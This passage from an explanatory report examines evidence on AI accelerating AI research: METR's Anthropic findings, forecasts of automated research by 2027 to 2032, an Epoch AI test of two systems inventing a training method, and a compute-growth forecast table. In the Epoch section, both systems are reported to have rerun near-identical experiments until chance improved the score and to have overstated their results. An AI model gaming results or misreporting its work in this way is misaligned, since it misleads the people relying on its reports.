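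There are reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Employees reported in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

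METR saw no sign that limits on methods, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view of these limits had changed several times during the investigation. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the findings as a sign that fully self-improving AI may be less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Anthropic's research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. In February, METR's Thomas Kwa had used a simple model, listed in METR's *Notes*, to predict that 99% of AI research would be automated around 2032. Todd's date requires the recent acceleration to continue, and one year of data can't establish that it will.

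### Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method

AI systems are much less impressive when they do a whole research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a way to improve a language model after pre-training. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

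On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method, which relied on prior knowledge, achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method made training much slower, and after a similar amount of time it achieved only 15%. Claude Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both systems repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

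Owen and Bye also tested newer systems that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task, so implementing ideas was an obstacle as well as coming up with them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and argues that most benchmarks of AI research cover only narrow tasks with easily checked results.

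These failures are consistent with METR's findings at Anthropic, where people still directed the research. An assistant can double a team's speed and still be unable to replace it. The Decoder makes the same distinction about another METR measure of what agents can achieve alone, and reports that only a controlled experiment, with the same researchers working with and without AI, would properly measure the speed-up. The Epoch AI test also covers only one invention. It is good evidence that the systems of mid-2026 couldn't do this kind of research unaided, but weak evidence of how soon their successors will be able to.

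### Forecasts under different assumptions

The table uses Whitfill's relation between effective compute and time horizon, so the growth rate of task length is γ times the combined growth rate of compute and methods. With γ at 0.45, fourfold growth in compute and 3.5-fold improvement in methods each year reproduce the old seven-month doubling time. If compute growth fell to 1.4-fold a year, methods would have to improve tenfold a year to keep that pace. The last two rows replace γ with the Chinchilla exponent, 0.155. At past growth rates, this exponent predicts much slower progress than METR has measured, so returns on these tasks are probably better than it implies, unless methods have improved far faster than 3.5-fold a year.

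| Gain in task length from ten times the effective compute | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly improvement in methods | Time for task length to double | Time for task length to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 4-fold | 3.5-fold, as in the past | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 2.8 times | 1.4-fold | 3.5-fold, unaffected by compute | 12 months | 3.2 years |
| 2.8 times | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold, slowing with compute | 29 months | 7.9 years |
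| 2.8 times | 1.4-fold | 10-fold, with help from AI | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 2.8 times | 4-fold | 49-fold, doubling the old pace | 3.5 months | 1 year |
| 1.4 times | 4-fold | 3.5-fold, as in the past | 20 months | 5.6 years |
| 1.4 times | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold, slowing with compute | 7 years | 23 years |
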